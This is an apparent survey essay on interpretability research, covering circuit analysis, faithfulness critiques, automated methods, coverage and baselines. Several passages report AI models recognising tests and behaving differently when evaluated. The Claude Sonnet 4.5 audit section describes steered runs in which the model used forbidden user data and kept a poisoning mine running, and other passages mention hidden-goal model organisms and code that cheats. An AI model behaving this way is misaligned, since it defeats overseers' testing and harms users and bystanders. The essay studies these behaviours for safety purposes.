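Many papers on language models would present findings like these as a successful explanation. AlgZoo shows how much such an explanation can leave out. But ARC's standard is unusually strict, and the 432-weight network may be hard for its size. Training has packed the task into 16 neurons, almost all essential. Gao's sparse models instead spread a computation out so that people can follow it.

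The argument has little force against pragmatic researchers, who have given up on complete explanations. It is awkward for the ambitious side because large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, and a complete explanation of one of these models would have to cover how it does them. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao expects rigorous work on small models to uncover recurring patterns that researchers can use to make their methods more efficient. He thinks even a method that can never run on a frontier model is useful if it lets researchers begin with few assumptions about what they will find. A commenter on his essay wanted the field to return to one-layer models and understand them fully before moving to two layers, then four.

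ARC is less interested in human understanding. It wants an algorithm that produces estimates automatically and works on large networks. It describes this goal as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability. Such an algorithm could estimate the probability of very rare behaviour. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a million random tests will probably miss it, but a calculation from the weights might detect it.

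### DeepMind's robustly useful settings

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to begin exploratory projects in a "robustly useful setting". By this Nanda's team means a setting that looks promising from several perspectives, so that its value does not depend on a single theory of impact. It often resembles future systems in some important way, and researchers are likely to find interesting behaviour and good proxy tasks there. The team admits that the idea is fuzzy and subjective. Its examples include:

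- how reasoning models compute their answers
- deception and other worrying behaviour in deployed models
- whether models have goals and beliefs
- what a model learns during fine-tuning

The team leaves toy models, constructed model organisms, and tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small off the list. It considers them so artificial and so far from frontier models that a researcher can easily spend a project on quirks that appear nowhere else. Frontier models are also worth studying because they show new behaviour. People had predicted for years that models would recognise tests and behave differently, but apart from minor signs nobody observed this until 2025, and a researcher who worked only on GPT-2 Small could not have studied it.

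The team usually prefers to wait when the available stand-ins for a future system are very poor. For example, some future models may reason in lists of numbers instead of words. The team considers detecting deception in them extremely important, but thinks the work is hard to do productively now because nobody knows what those models will look like. Gao's preference for small models is partly a bet that researchers can develop the necessary understanding in advance.

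The team says great projects are possible with artificial models despite the exclusion, but it expects these projects to have a more convincing North Star and proxy task than others. It is enthusiastic about model organisms that have one specific safety-related property, and less so about attempts to build a general imitation of a misaligned future model. Researchers can now train a model on invented documents to give it a hidden goal or make it aware of tests. The team notes that in one auditing game with such a model, the investigators' dataset included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated search.

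The warning about quirks is reasonable, but the post gives no examples of toy findings that failed to transfer. It also lists superposition among the topics that have stayed relevant for years and across architectures. Elhage's network would probably have met the higher standard, because researchers had already found neurons in real networks that respond to unrelated things, and the toy network tested a possible explanation in a way that was impossible in those networks. AlgZoo has a weaker claim under DeepMind's criteria, because ARC offers it as a test for complete explanations, and finding the second-largest number in a list does not resemble anything worrying in a frontier model.

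### Circuit analysis on a model with 70 billion weights

In 2023 Tom Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether circuit analysis, which researchers had developed mostly on small models, still worked on Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model. They studied how the model answers multiple-choice questions with a letter. Their methods included measuring each component's direct contribution to the answer and activation patching, which swaps activations between runs.

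The researchers used the tools to identify the attention heads and neuron layers with the largest direct effect on the answer, including "correct letter" heads, which attend to the label of the right option and promote that letter. They could also reduce the information these heads used to a few dimensions without hurting performance on the task.

The explanation held up less well. The small set of dimensions seemed to represent an option's place in the list, such as "the third item", but this accounted for only part of what the heads did when the researchers replaced the usual A, B, C and D with random letters. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite this study against the field, but explanations of small models can also be partial. ARC recognised some of the parts of a model with 432 weights but could not account for the whole.

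Induction heads are a more encouraging case. In 2022 Anthropic's researchers had strong causal evidence that these heads account for much of the ability to learn from context in small attention-only models. For larger models that also have neuron layers, the evidence was mostly correlational, although the same kinds of heads appeared at the same point in training as the ability. The mechanism seems to carry over, but it is harder to establish how much of a large model's ability it explains.

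Repeating a pattern is a simple skill, as useful to a small model as to a large one. Answering multiple-choice questions also requires knowledge. Lieberum's group mainly studied how Chinchilla turns its choice into a letter, and did not explain how it determines which answer is correct.

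## Which behaviours to study, and whether to go deep or broad

Lieberum's group could study Chinchilla in detail because they chose a behaviour in which the model's output is a single letter. Every circuit project begins by choosing a behaviour and deciding how long to study it. Researchers can spend months on one narrow skill in one model, or they can run an automated method over thousands of prompts and accept a rougher account of each. The best-known deep study is of a small grammatical skill in GPT-2 Small. Many groups have checked it since 2022, so it shows what depth can achieve and what it can miss.

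### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the likely mistake is "John", the subject. The researchers built test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. For each sentence they compared the two names' logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit was higher 99.3% of the time. It was 3.56 higher on average, a gap that makes one name about 35 times as likely as the other.

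A person could solve the task by listing the names, discarding any that appears twice and giving the one left. The researchers found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads do something close to this, and sorted those heads into seven classes.

| Class | What its heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | At the word after the first "John", they record that "John" came just before. |
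| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", they attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before. |
| Induction heads | They produce the same signal by another route, using what the previous-token heads recorded. |
| S-inhibition heads | At the final "to", they read that signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John". |
| Name movers | At the final "to", they attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. |
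| Negative name movers | They lower the score of the name they attend to. |
| Backup name movers | They take over the copying if the name movers stop working. |

The researchers worked backwards from the output using a technique they called path patching. They took a head's activation from a similar sentence with three unrelated names, sent it along one route to a chosen later component, and recomputed the answer. If the correct name's lead shrank, the route mattered. This led them to the three name movers. To check that these heads copy names, they calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

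Next they looked for heads that affect where the name movers attend, and found four S-inhibition heads. These send two signals, one about which name is repeated and a stronger one about where it first occurred. The researchers expected the behaviour to collapse when they removed all three name movers at once, but the lead fell by only 5% because other heads had started copying the name. They called the eight strongest "backup name movers". They guessed that the backups arose because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

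#### Testing the circuit

To test faithfulness, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The average keeps the grammar of the sentence but loses the information about which name is repeated. If $F(M)$ is the right name's average lead in the full model and $F(C)$ is its lead when only the circuit is intact, then

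$$\frac{F(C)}{F(M)} \approx \frac{3.10}{3.56} \approx 87\%$$

This score cannot show that the circuit is complete. If a model had two copies of the same mechanism, a circuit containing only one copy could still score 100%. The researchers therefore also removed sets of heads, $K$, from both the circuit and the full model and measured the difference:

$$\bigl|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\bigr|$$

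Choosing $K$ at random, or removing a whole class of heads, produced only a small difference. Searching for the worst set produced a difference of 3.09, almost as large as the original lead. A simpler circuit without backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's lead, closer than the complete circuit did, but the other tests easily showed that it was missing important heads.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. The model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, so repeating both names should confuse it. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect. They acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

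The study did not analyse the model's blocks of neurons (MLPs). Removing all the MLPs after the first made the model unable to do the task, though removing any one of them did little harm. The circuit that scored 87% had every MLP running, and nobody had explained what they contributed. The researchers also could not say why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

### What later work found missing

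Other methods have found largely the same heads. An automated method in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) showed "significant but not perfect agreement" with the original analysis. Later studies mostly dispute how much of the behaviour these heads explain.

The 87% score depends heavily on how researchers test the circuit. When Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, replaced connections between components instead of whole heads, the typical score rose well above 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Taking replacement activations from a single other sentence, instead of an average, lowered the score. Scores also varied widely between prompts. Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of replacement partly defines the task.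 If researchers set activations to zero, the circuit has to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, whereas an average over similar sentences already supplies that information.

Average scores can also hide bad cases. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compared the circuit's predictions with the model's on a million pairs of sentences, using one sentence of each pair to supply the replacement activations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions, which is zero when they are identical, averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64 in the worst case. Many of the worst cases involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspected that heads outside the circuit become active in those contexts. Their test was harsher than the original because the two sentences in a pair could have different objects and places. A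 circuit for comparing years performed much better under the same test.

The original study also grouped sentences beginning "When Mary and John went" with those beginning "When John and Mary went", which have the same answer. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) traced the task with sparse autoencoders and found differences between the circuits for the two name orders. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced each prompt separately and found that GPT-2's circuits depend strongly on the order of the names.

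The most serious gap is that the published circuit rarely reproduces the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-2 Small on 100,000 sentences, and the model preferred the wrong name in 884 of them. The circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of its errors. In the remaining error cases the circuit chose the right name, so it cannot explain why the model failed. Because errors are so rare, the circuit still agrees with the model on about 98.8% of sentences overall.

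Zhang and colleagues then searched for heads that would restore the errors. Adding 63 head-position pairs raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% in a fresh test, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. A simple bias towards the wrong name, tuned to lose as many correct answers, reproduced only 20% of the errors. They then replaced what the added heads had read from the object word with what they would have read from "snack", which restored the right name in 107 of the 137 newly recovered errors. The object being given therefore affects which name the model picks, which fits the earlier finding about kisses and necklaces. The study does not identify which property of the object matters.

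### Methods that cover more ground

A team ran many experiments by hand to find the indirect-object circuit, and the result covered one task in one small model. Several groups have tried to automate parts of the work.

#### Automated circuit discovery

In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC, a program that finds circuits by deleting connections. The researcher supplies prompts for a task and a second set in which the relevant information has changed. The program starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each connection's signal with the signal from a changed prompt. If the model's predictions move by less than a chosen threshold, it removes that connection permanently. On the task of comparing years, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 Small, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It also recovered all five types of component in the earlier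 circuit.

Agreement with a handmade circuit is a useful check, but the handmade circuit may be incomplete. Miller and colleagues tested ACDC on tiny networks whose algorithm they already knew. It recovered the right circuit perfectly when they defined that circuit with the same kind of replacement that ACDC used, but not when they used a different definition. On the indirect-object task, Zhang and colleagues found that ACDC's circuit reproduced only 11.8% of the model's errors. ACDC's search favours circuits that match all of the model's predictions, including the wrong ones, but the model makes so few errors that matching them improves the result little. Giving errors half the total weight during the search raised agreement on them from 9.3% to 37.0%, but reduced agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

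#### Sparse feature circuits

ACDC returns a list of heads and neuron blocks, and somebody still has to work out what each one does. In 2024 Samuel Marks and colleagues instead built circuits out of sparse autoencoder features, which people can often interpret. They trained autoencoders at many places in a model, estimated how much each active feature affected the answer, and kept the features and connections with the largest effects. For grammatical agreement in Pythia-70M, a small open model, about 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 individual neurons to account for half.

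They also used a circuit to edit a classifier that had learned to rely on gender when identifying people's professions from their biographies. People read the descriptions of the features in the circuit and removed those that concerned gender, and the classifier then relied on gender much less. The group also ran the whole process without supervision and produced thousands of circuits for behaviours that a clustering program had picked out, though far fewer people have examined these than have examined the indirect-object circuit.

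#### Explanations written by language models

Labelling thousands or millions of features by hand is impractical, so researchers use a language model to do it. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron was active and wrote an explanation, then used the explanation to guess how active the neuron would be on each word of other passages. The explanation's score measured how well those guesses matched the real activations. Of about 307,000 neurons, over 1,000 had explanations that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly.

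Franco and colleagues adapted a later version of this method to the signals between attention heads. A language model describes what the passages with the strongest signal have in common, and a judge uses the description to tell those passages from random ones. They counted a signal as interpretable if the judge accepted the strong passages reliably more often than the random ones. On the indirect-object task, 63% of signals passed in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. Passing only requires doing better than chance, so a description can pass and still be too broad. In GPT-2 Small, about a third of the passages that the judge accepted for a typical signal were random ones.

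#### Attribution graphs

In March 2025 Anthropic described a method for tracing how a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, arrives at its next token. The researchers:

1. train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to imitate the model's neurons with a larger number of sparse features
2. run the model on one prompt, with these features in place of the neurons and an error term for whatever they miss
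3. calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and discard the weak connections
4. group and label the remaining features, then change some of them in the real model to check that the answer changes as the graph predicts

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, the model activated features for Texas, which then contributed to the answer "Austin". The model answered "Sacramento" when the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features.

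Anthropic reported that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and each took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of tens of words. The researchers said the published examples came from the successful quarter.

The method also holds attention fixed, so it can show that information about a name moved from one word to another, but not why a head attended to that name. It would miss most of the mechanism in the indirect-object task, where the important question is why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". Franco and colleagues address this gap. For each attention decision, they look for the smallest set of earlier signals whose removal would stop the head from attending to that word, then repeat the search on the components that sent those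 signals. Their program traces a prompt from a single run of the model. They also applied it to the Dallas question in Gemma-2 2B, and it returned a labelled graph for the answer "Austin".

#### Agents that explain circuits

After a program finds a circuit, people still have to explain it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave this job to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. They supplied the components of six circuits from published studies. For each component, the agent proposed several hypotheses, tested them with experiments and revised them, using about 14 tool calls on average. It then grouped components with similar roles. GPT-5 judged whether the agent's explanations matched those of the human researchers.

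The agent often agreed with the published explanations, but it did no better than a simpler baseline in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and answered once. The agreement was also hard to interpret because Claude listed specific heads and their roles in the indirect-object circuit from memory when given no experimental results. When the researchers scrambled the results, Claude's explanations became much worse once more than about 70% of the input was noise, so it was not simply reciting what it remembered.

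Some disagreements came from errors in the published explanations. One study had labelled a head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but in 150 ordinary passages the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that doesn't need a human reference answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. By this measure, the experts' published groupings were usually more coherent than the agent's, which were more coherent than random ones.

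Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* proposes a more ambitious agent that would take a doctor's question about a diagnosis, find the responsible parts of the model, and correct them permanently. This is a research agenda, with no results yet.

### Measuring coverage

These methods are hard to compare because some explain a few prompts thoroughly and others explain many prompts partially. Coverage combines the two. Suppose researchers choose $N$ prompts. For each prompt $i$, let $e_i$ be 1 if they have a satisfactory explanation and 0 if not, and let $c_i$ be the share of the model's computation that the explanation captures. Then

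$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i\,c_i = p\,\bar{c}$$

where $p$ is the share of prompts explained and $\bar{c}$ is the average share of the computation captured on those prompts.

In a made-up example, a broad method captures 40% of the computation on 25% of prompts, so its coverage is $0.25 \times 0.4 = 10\%$. A deep study captures 90% of the computation on one kind of prompt, which makes up 1 in 10,000 prompts, so its coverage is $0.0001 \times 0.9 = 0.009\%$. Reaching 10% with deep studies would take more than 1,100 of them, each on a different, equally common kind of prompt.

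In practice nobody knows $\bar{c}$. The 87% score for the indirect-object circuit measures how much of one name's lead over another the circuit preserves when all the neurons are left running. The circuit captures a smaller share of the computation than that, and researchers disagree on how to measure that share. The scoring method also gives results above 100% under some tests, so it does not measure a share.

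Measured coverage also depends on which prompts people count. In a sample of everyday use, a rare and dangerous behaviour contributes almost nothing to the average, as with GPT-2's 884 errors in 100,000 sentences. An auditor looking for deception would want coverage of prompts on which a model might deceive, and that could be near zero even if coverage of everyday use were high.

### Why published successes overstate the field's reach

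Researchers seldom choose behaviours at random. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, a 2026 study of the indirect-object task, explains that the task "has the right shape": the answer is one token, which makes it easy to score, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there is earlier work for comparison. These are good reasons for choosing a task, and other researchers have the same reasons. As a result, most of what the field knows about circuits comes from behaviours with a few features in common:

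- They are short, so there are few words and few steps to trace.
- They are frequent, so researchers can average over many examples and the model performs them reliably.
- They are easy to isolate, because a small change to the prompt removes the behaviour and leaves the rest of the sentence alone.
- The model decides them at one token, so a single number measures success.

Of the six circuits in the agent study by Haklay and colleagues, four came from GPT-2 models and two concerned indirect objects. Zhang and colleagues also had to be selective in their study of errors. They tested subtraction only on Llama-3.1 8B, because the other two models split numbers into separate digits and so needed several tokens to answer. They also left out the comparison of years, since GPT-2 Small reportedly makes no errors on it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* warns that findings from small models and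 single tokens may not transfer to realistic use, where models write long answers.

Another made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 20% of a model's behaviours are easy and researchers can explain 80% of those, while they can explain only 10% of the others. Across all behaviours the success rate would be

$$0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 24\%$$

If researchers choose easy behaviours for 90 of 100 projects, they will succeed in about 73. If they publish only the successes, a reader will see 73 explanations, 72 of them of easy behaviours, and might reasonably conclude that researchers can explain most of what models do. Anthropic's success rate of a quarter is more informative than a set of successful examples because it includes failures. But it covers only prompts that the researchers chose to try, so the rate for randomly chosen prompts could be lower.

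The selection effect limits what we can infer about other behaviours from the successful explanations, though it does not make those explanations wrong. It also affects the tools, because people who develop a new method usually test it on the same few tasks. Those tasks are now so well known that a language model can give the answers from memory.

### Choosing a behaviour by importance and neglect

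Easy behaviours are a sensible place to develop a method, but ease is a poor guide to which behaviours are worth understanding. People who compare charitable causes often ask how important, tractable and neglected each problem is. Neglect matters because the tenth group to study a behaviour usually learns less than the first. The table applies these criteria to three behaviours that matter for safety. The ratings are rough judgements rather than measurements.

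| Behaviour | Tractability | Importance | Neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | High. Researchers can compare harmful and harmless requests, and the first few words usually reveal the decision. | Medium. It matters for misuse, but testers can see most failures in the output. | Low. Many groups have studied it since 2024. |
| Evaluation awareness | Medium. Researchers can compare test prompts with realistic ones, but nobody knows for certain what the model has recognised. | High. It undermines the behavioural tests that developers rely on. | Medium. It became prominent only in 2025, and the clearest cases are in closed models. |
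| Reasoning in writing | Low for circuits, higher for coarser methods. | High. The most capable models solve hard problems this way. | High, at least for circuit methods, which mostly stop at one token. |

Like the indirect-object task, refusal has a clean contrast between prompts, a decision near the start of the answer, and a direction in the activations that controls much of the behaviour. These properties make it a good test for a new method, since researchers already know roughly what the method should find. But success on refusal is weak evidence that the method will work on behaviours that lack these properties.

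Evaluation awareness is hard to study because there is no single token at which the model decides, and a model can recognise a test without saying so. It is still a better candidate for a long study than this difficulty suggests, because a deeper account might show how much of the awareness remains after steering, a question that the tests of Claude Mythos Preview left open. Such a study would need access to a model that shows the behaviour clearly.

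Reasoning models are the hardest case for circuit analysis. Suppose a model writes 500 tokens before it answers, and a graph for each token takes two hours to interpret. Interpreting them all would take 1,000 hours and still not show which steps mattered. Researchers have made more progress by starting with the written reasoning and looking inside the model only at important points, as Venhoff and Arcuschin did with backtracking. Their method did not explain the mechanism, but it showed them where to look for it. Academic groups can also do this work on open models.

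Behaviours are often neglected because they are hard to study, and a group that takes one on may have nothing to publish for a long time. This is a good reason to keep some easy projects, particularly for students, but a weaker reason to add another GPT-2 Small circuit to the many that exist, unless it tests something the earlier ones could not.

### What depth and breadth each teach

The indirect-object study revealed facts about language models that a quick survey would probably have missed. A program that ranks heads by how much performance drops without them would have rated the name movers as unimportant, since removing all three reduced performance by only 5%. The researchers had to trace the routes between heads, and look again after the removal, to learn that the name movers did most of the copying and that other heads could take over from them. They also found heads that work against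 the right answer. The discovery of these replacement and opposing heads has affected how people interpret ablation experiments in other models.

A deep study of one behaviour also gives other researchers something to test against. ACDC's developers could check their program against circuits people had already found by hand, and critics of faithfulness scores needed a detailed claim to examine. Wang and colleagues compared their study to biologists' close work on a single species, which also teaches biologists about other species.

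Breadth is the better way to learn how far such a finding extends. Franco and colleagues found that the order of the names has a large effect on the circuit in GPT-2, whereas in Pythia-160M smaller changes of wording matter more. Across four languages, the same components performed the task, but the signals between them often differed. A team that studied one model in English, however carefully, could not have discovered either fact. It also could not have estimated how often its method fails, which requires trying the method on many prompts and reporting all the results.

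Zhang and colleagues' study of errors needed both breadth and depth. The broad test showed that the published circuit was missing something, and close tracing found the effect of the object word. They could recognise the gap only because an earlier team had described the circuit in enough detail for the description to be checked against particular sentences and found wrong.

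## Beating baselines, and when to build a new method

Wang and colleagues tested their indirect-object circuit by comparing its behaviour with that of GPT-2 Small, and later critics did the same. This comparison can show that an explanation is wrong or incomplete, but not whether it is useful or whether someone could have learned the same thing with less effort. Some researchers therefore want to test interpretability methods against simpler methods on tasks outside interpretability.

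### Baselines, proxy tasks and North Stars

A downstream task has a goal that makes no reference to interpretability. Making a model more honest is a downstream task, but finding the circuit for a behaviour is not, because only an interpretability method could succeed at it. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, interpretability researcher Samuel Marks suggests several baselines, or simpler methods to beat, for the honesty task. A researcher could instruct the model to be honest, put honest examples in its prompt, or fine-tune it on those examples.

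Marks asks for a "fair fight", in which the baselines work under the same restrictions as the new method. In a "no holds barred" contest, competitors may also collect better data. For example, SHIFT, his group's method for removing gender features from a classifier of professions, was limited to training data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. Marks concedes that anyone allowed to write a few biographies of male nurses could have done better, but he thinks a fair fight is still enough to show that an insight is real.

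*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Nanda's team, also requires a proxy task to track progress towards a North Star, a real goal whose achievement would help AGI go well. Apart from this requirement, a proxy task is almost the same as a downstream task. The team prefers the term "proxy task" because beating a baseline can show that an insight is true without showing that it matters, and because the word "proxy" reminds researchers that the task is not the goal.

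To build a proxy task, the team works from the goal down to the experiment:

1. Start with a theory of change, such as catching an AI that is scheming against its developers.
2. Choose one part of that problem as the North Star, such as detecting deception in future systems.
3. Find something measurable today, such as whether a method can detect a model lying about having faked its software tests.
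4. Ask whether success would change your mind. If you could solve the task and still not believe you were closer to the North Star, you need a different task.

The third step can fail. Researchers first have to find natural examples of lying and give good reasons to think the model is lying rather than confused. The team considers it reasonable to postpone work on lie detection until better examples exist. Researchers can also add artificial restrictions to make a current task more like future ones. For example, they can imitate a model whose work is too advanced for people to judge by not reading the current model's outputs and showing them only to a weaker model.

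### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The DeepMind team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The North Star was to stop models acting differently when tested, and the proxy task was to suppress that behaviour in a model that already showed it. According to the team, steering raised measured misalignment from 0% to roughly 8%. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model, gives a more cautious account.

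Anthropic's researchers first compared versions of the model from different points in training, looking for features that had grown more active on honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. One was for "fake or suspicious content". Another concerned "rationalism and AI safety", according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, and both responded to emails designed to lure the model into blackmail. The researchers then steered against such features. They also built steering vectors from pairs of contrasting prompts. *Tim Hua's Shortform* gives the example of introducing a scenario as fiction or as real.

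The researchers then ran an automated audit, in which the auditor set up scenarios and they compared the model's behaviour with and without steering. In one scenario, Sonnet had to train a content filter to beat a competitor and had access to 4.1 million samples of user data marked "do not use". Without steering, it left the data out, citing privacy law and the users' lack of consent. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature inhibited, it used the data and wrote that it was violating the policy. In another scenario, Sonnet ran a mine whose runoff was poisoning nearby villages. The unsteered model identified the scenario as a test and refused to take part. The steered model kept production going after reading that 47 patients had acute poisoning.

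These are single transcripts, which vary from run to run. Across the audits, Anthropic saw that settings that made Sonnet mention tests less often also tended to make it misbehave more, though the trend was noisy. No setting made it behave worse than two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1.

#### What the steering result leaves open

Steering shows that changing a representation can change behaviour, but not how much that representation matters without intervention, so Anthropic tested this separately. It ran 100 honeypot prompts ten times each and checked whether the activity of four features predicted what the model did. It had to use an earlier version of Sonnet because the finished model mentioned being tested so often that too few other runs were left for comparison. In runs where the model did not mention a test, the features predicted misbehaviour better than chance,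 but only weakly. Anthropic concluded that the "fake or suspicious content" feature was probably part of the reason Sonnet's behaviour on honeypots had improved during training.

There are also several explanations for the steering result itself:

- **Where the effect comes from.** An internal recognition of tests might both prompt Sonnet to mention them and restrain its behaviour. Alternatively, writing "this is a test" might be what restrains it.
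- **What the recognition does.** Anthropic notes that Sonnet need not have been strategically deceiving anyone. Recognising a test might simply remind it of its ethical principles.
- **What the vector contains.** The DeepMind team asks whether it captures awareness of fictional scenarios and not of tests. To check whether it also carries concepts related to misbehaviour, researchers could steer an older model that seldom recognises tests. If its behaviour worsened just as much, the vector itself would be the likelier cause.

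The tests are also contrived, as the DeepMind team acknowledges, so neither the 0% nor the 8% rate is an estimate of how often Sonnet would misbehave in real use. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, could not rule out that awareness of being tested had lowered the model's rates of deception. Anthropic concluded that developers need more realistic tests and that examining a model's internals should become a standard part of pre-release audits.

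The experiment succeeded more clearly as a comparison of methods. The DeepMind team reported that a steering vector from a single pair of prompts worked best. Sparse autoencoders did not beat it, although in 2024 the team would have expected them to make this kind of steering easier. The problem has also grown. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, although the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

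### The argument for an outside test

The idea is older than the DeepMind team's pivot. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, said on the AXRP podcast in 2023 that most interpretability work in AI safety aimed at basic understanding. He wanted more engineering applications, partly because they would show whether the field was making progress.

One of Marks's two reasons to doubt an interpretability result that no one has applied is that it may be illusory, like the saliency maps that looked just as convincing when the network's weights were random. Researchers now test for such illusions routinely, but they invented most of the tests after the claims had been made, and they still make each new kind of claim before there is a standard way to test it. Trying a result on a downstream task avoids this delay, because an illusory result should fail there.

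A true result may also be unimportant. Marks imagines discovering that a rounding error makes GPT-2's internal vector for the phrase "tough luck" 1.00001 times too long. In other cases, importance is harder to judge, and Marks compares these to neuroscience. Some people once hoped neuroscience would produce a truth serum, but as far as he knows, no drug based on it works better as one than alcohol. It is hard to tell from the discoveries alone whether neuroscientists are one insight away from success or a hundred. Beating a baseline, even on a toy problem, is some evidence that they are close.

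One reader objected that information theory proved useful far beyond its original purpose, and that its elegance was the best sign it would. Marks replied that plenty of elegant mathematics has no use, and that a few successful applications are stronger evidence.

The DeepMind team learned the same lesson when it improved the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders without finding out how useful the autoencoders were. It thinks it would have struggled to decide how much effort to put into them without trying them on tasks.

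#### What a loss to a baseline means

A method's advantage over baselines can disappear when someone finds a better baseline. Marks later learned that deleting gendered words from the biographies and training an ordinary classifier did about as well as SHIFT. He now worries that SHIFT is just a fancy way of deleting words, and will keep worrying until someone finds a task where SHIFT succeeds and deletion fails.

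The type of baseline that wins also matters. In a discussion of DeepMind's results, Marks argued that losing to another interpretability method counts mainly against the method that lost, while losing to an ordinary method suggests that the task did not need interpretability. A classifier that nobody tries to understand counts as ordinary here, even if it reads activations. He also thought researchers had chosen tasks badly, because interpretability never had a realistic chance of helping with many of them.

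His follow-up, *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, explains how to choose better. Machine learning is very good at turning data and feedback into behaviour, so "If you can behaviorally observe the problem, you can fix the problem." Flattery and weakness to jailbreaks are visible in a model's answers, and interpretability will probably lose on them. It has a better chance where something prevents the usual approach from working:

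- **Nobody can judge the behaviour.** A model may write code that cheats in ways too subtle for reviewers to notice, while representing internally that it is cheating.
- **Nobody can collect the right data.** If every X-ray showing pneumonia comes from one hospital and every healthy one from another, a classifier may learn to recognise the hospital. Fixing the data might mean moving sick patients.

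One commenter doubted that the second kind of problem would arise often if developers spent as much effort on data as on interpretability. That may be true of the hospital example, which money could solve. Test awareness is harder to dismiss. The DeepMind team notes that models can recognise text written by a language model, which rules out most of the easy ways to make a test look real. Marks suggests that if a model would misbehave only when it had an opportunity and believed nobody was testing it, researchers could supply the opportunity and use the model's internals to change the belief. Anthropic tried essentially this with Sonnet.

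### Whether anyone can act on the result

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a May 2026 position paper by Hadas Orgad and colleagues, proposes a broader test. Work is actionable if its insights lead someone, such as a developer, doctor or regulator, to make a decision outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have made.

Actionability has two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from "could inform safety research" to complete instructions. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. Anthropic's use of internals to audit Claude scores high on both. Work on the indirect-object circuit scores low on both because it included no particular recommendation, although Orgad and colleagues call such exploratory work imperative. They give a similar example from 2021, when researchers proposed that neuron layers act as a memory that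 looks up facts. Others later built on this idea to edit the facts that models recall, and tested the edits.

Their checklist for researchers has six steps:

1. Define a specific problem that the work should eventually help solve.
2. Identify who will use the result.
3. Say which decisions or changes it makes possible.
4. Carry out the proposed action and show its effects.
5. Test it on large models and realistic data.
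6. Judge success by whether it beats standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning, holds up across settings, leaves other abilities intact, and gives its users explanations they can use.

As evidence of a problem, the paper reports that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. The workshop was about actionable interpretability, so the figure may understate the problem elsewhere, though one reviewer's objection was enough to count a paper. The figure measures reviewers' opinions, and nobody has checked how many of the unflagged papers led anyone to do anything.

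Orgad and colleagues attribute the problem largely to incentives. Reviewers accept papers for new methods without asking for an application, and may dismiss applications as mere engineering. Elsewhere in machine learning, a new method has to improve on an established benchmark.

### When the task replaces the goal

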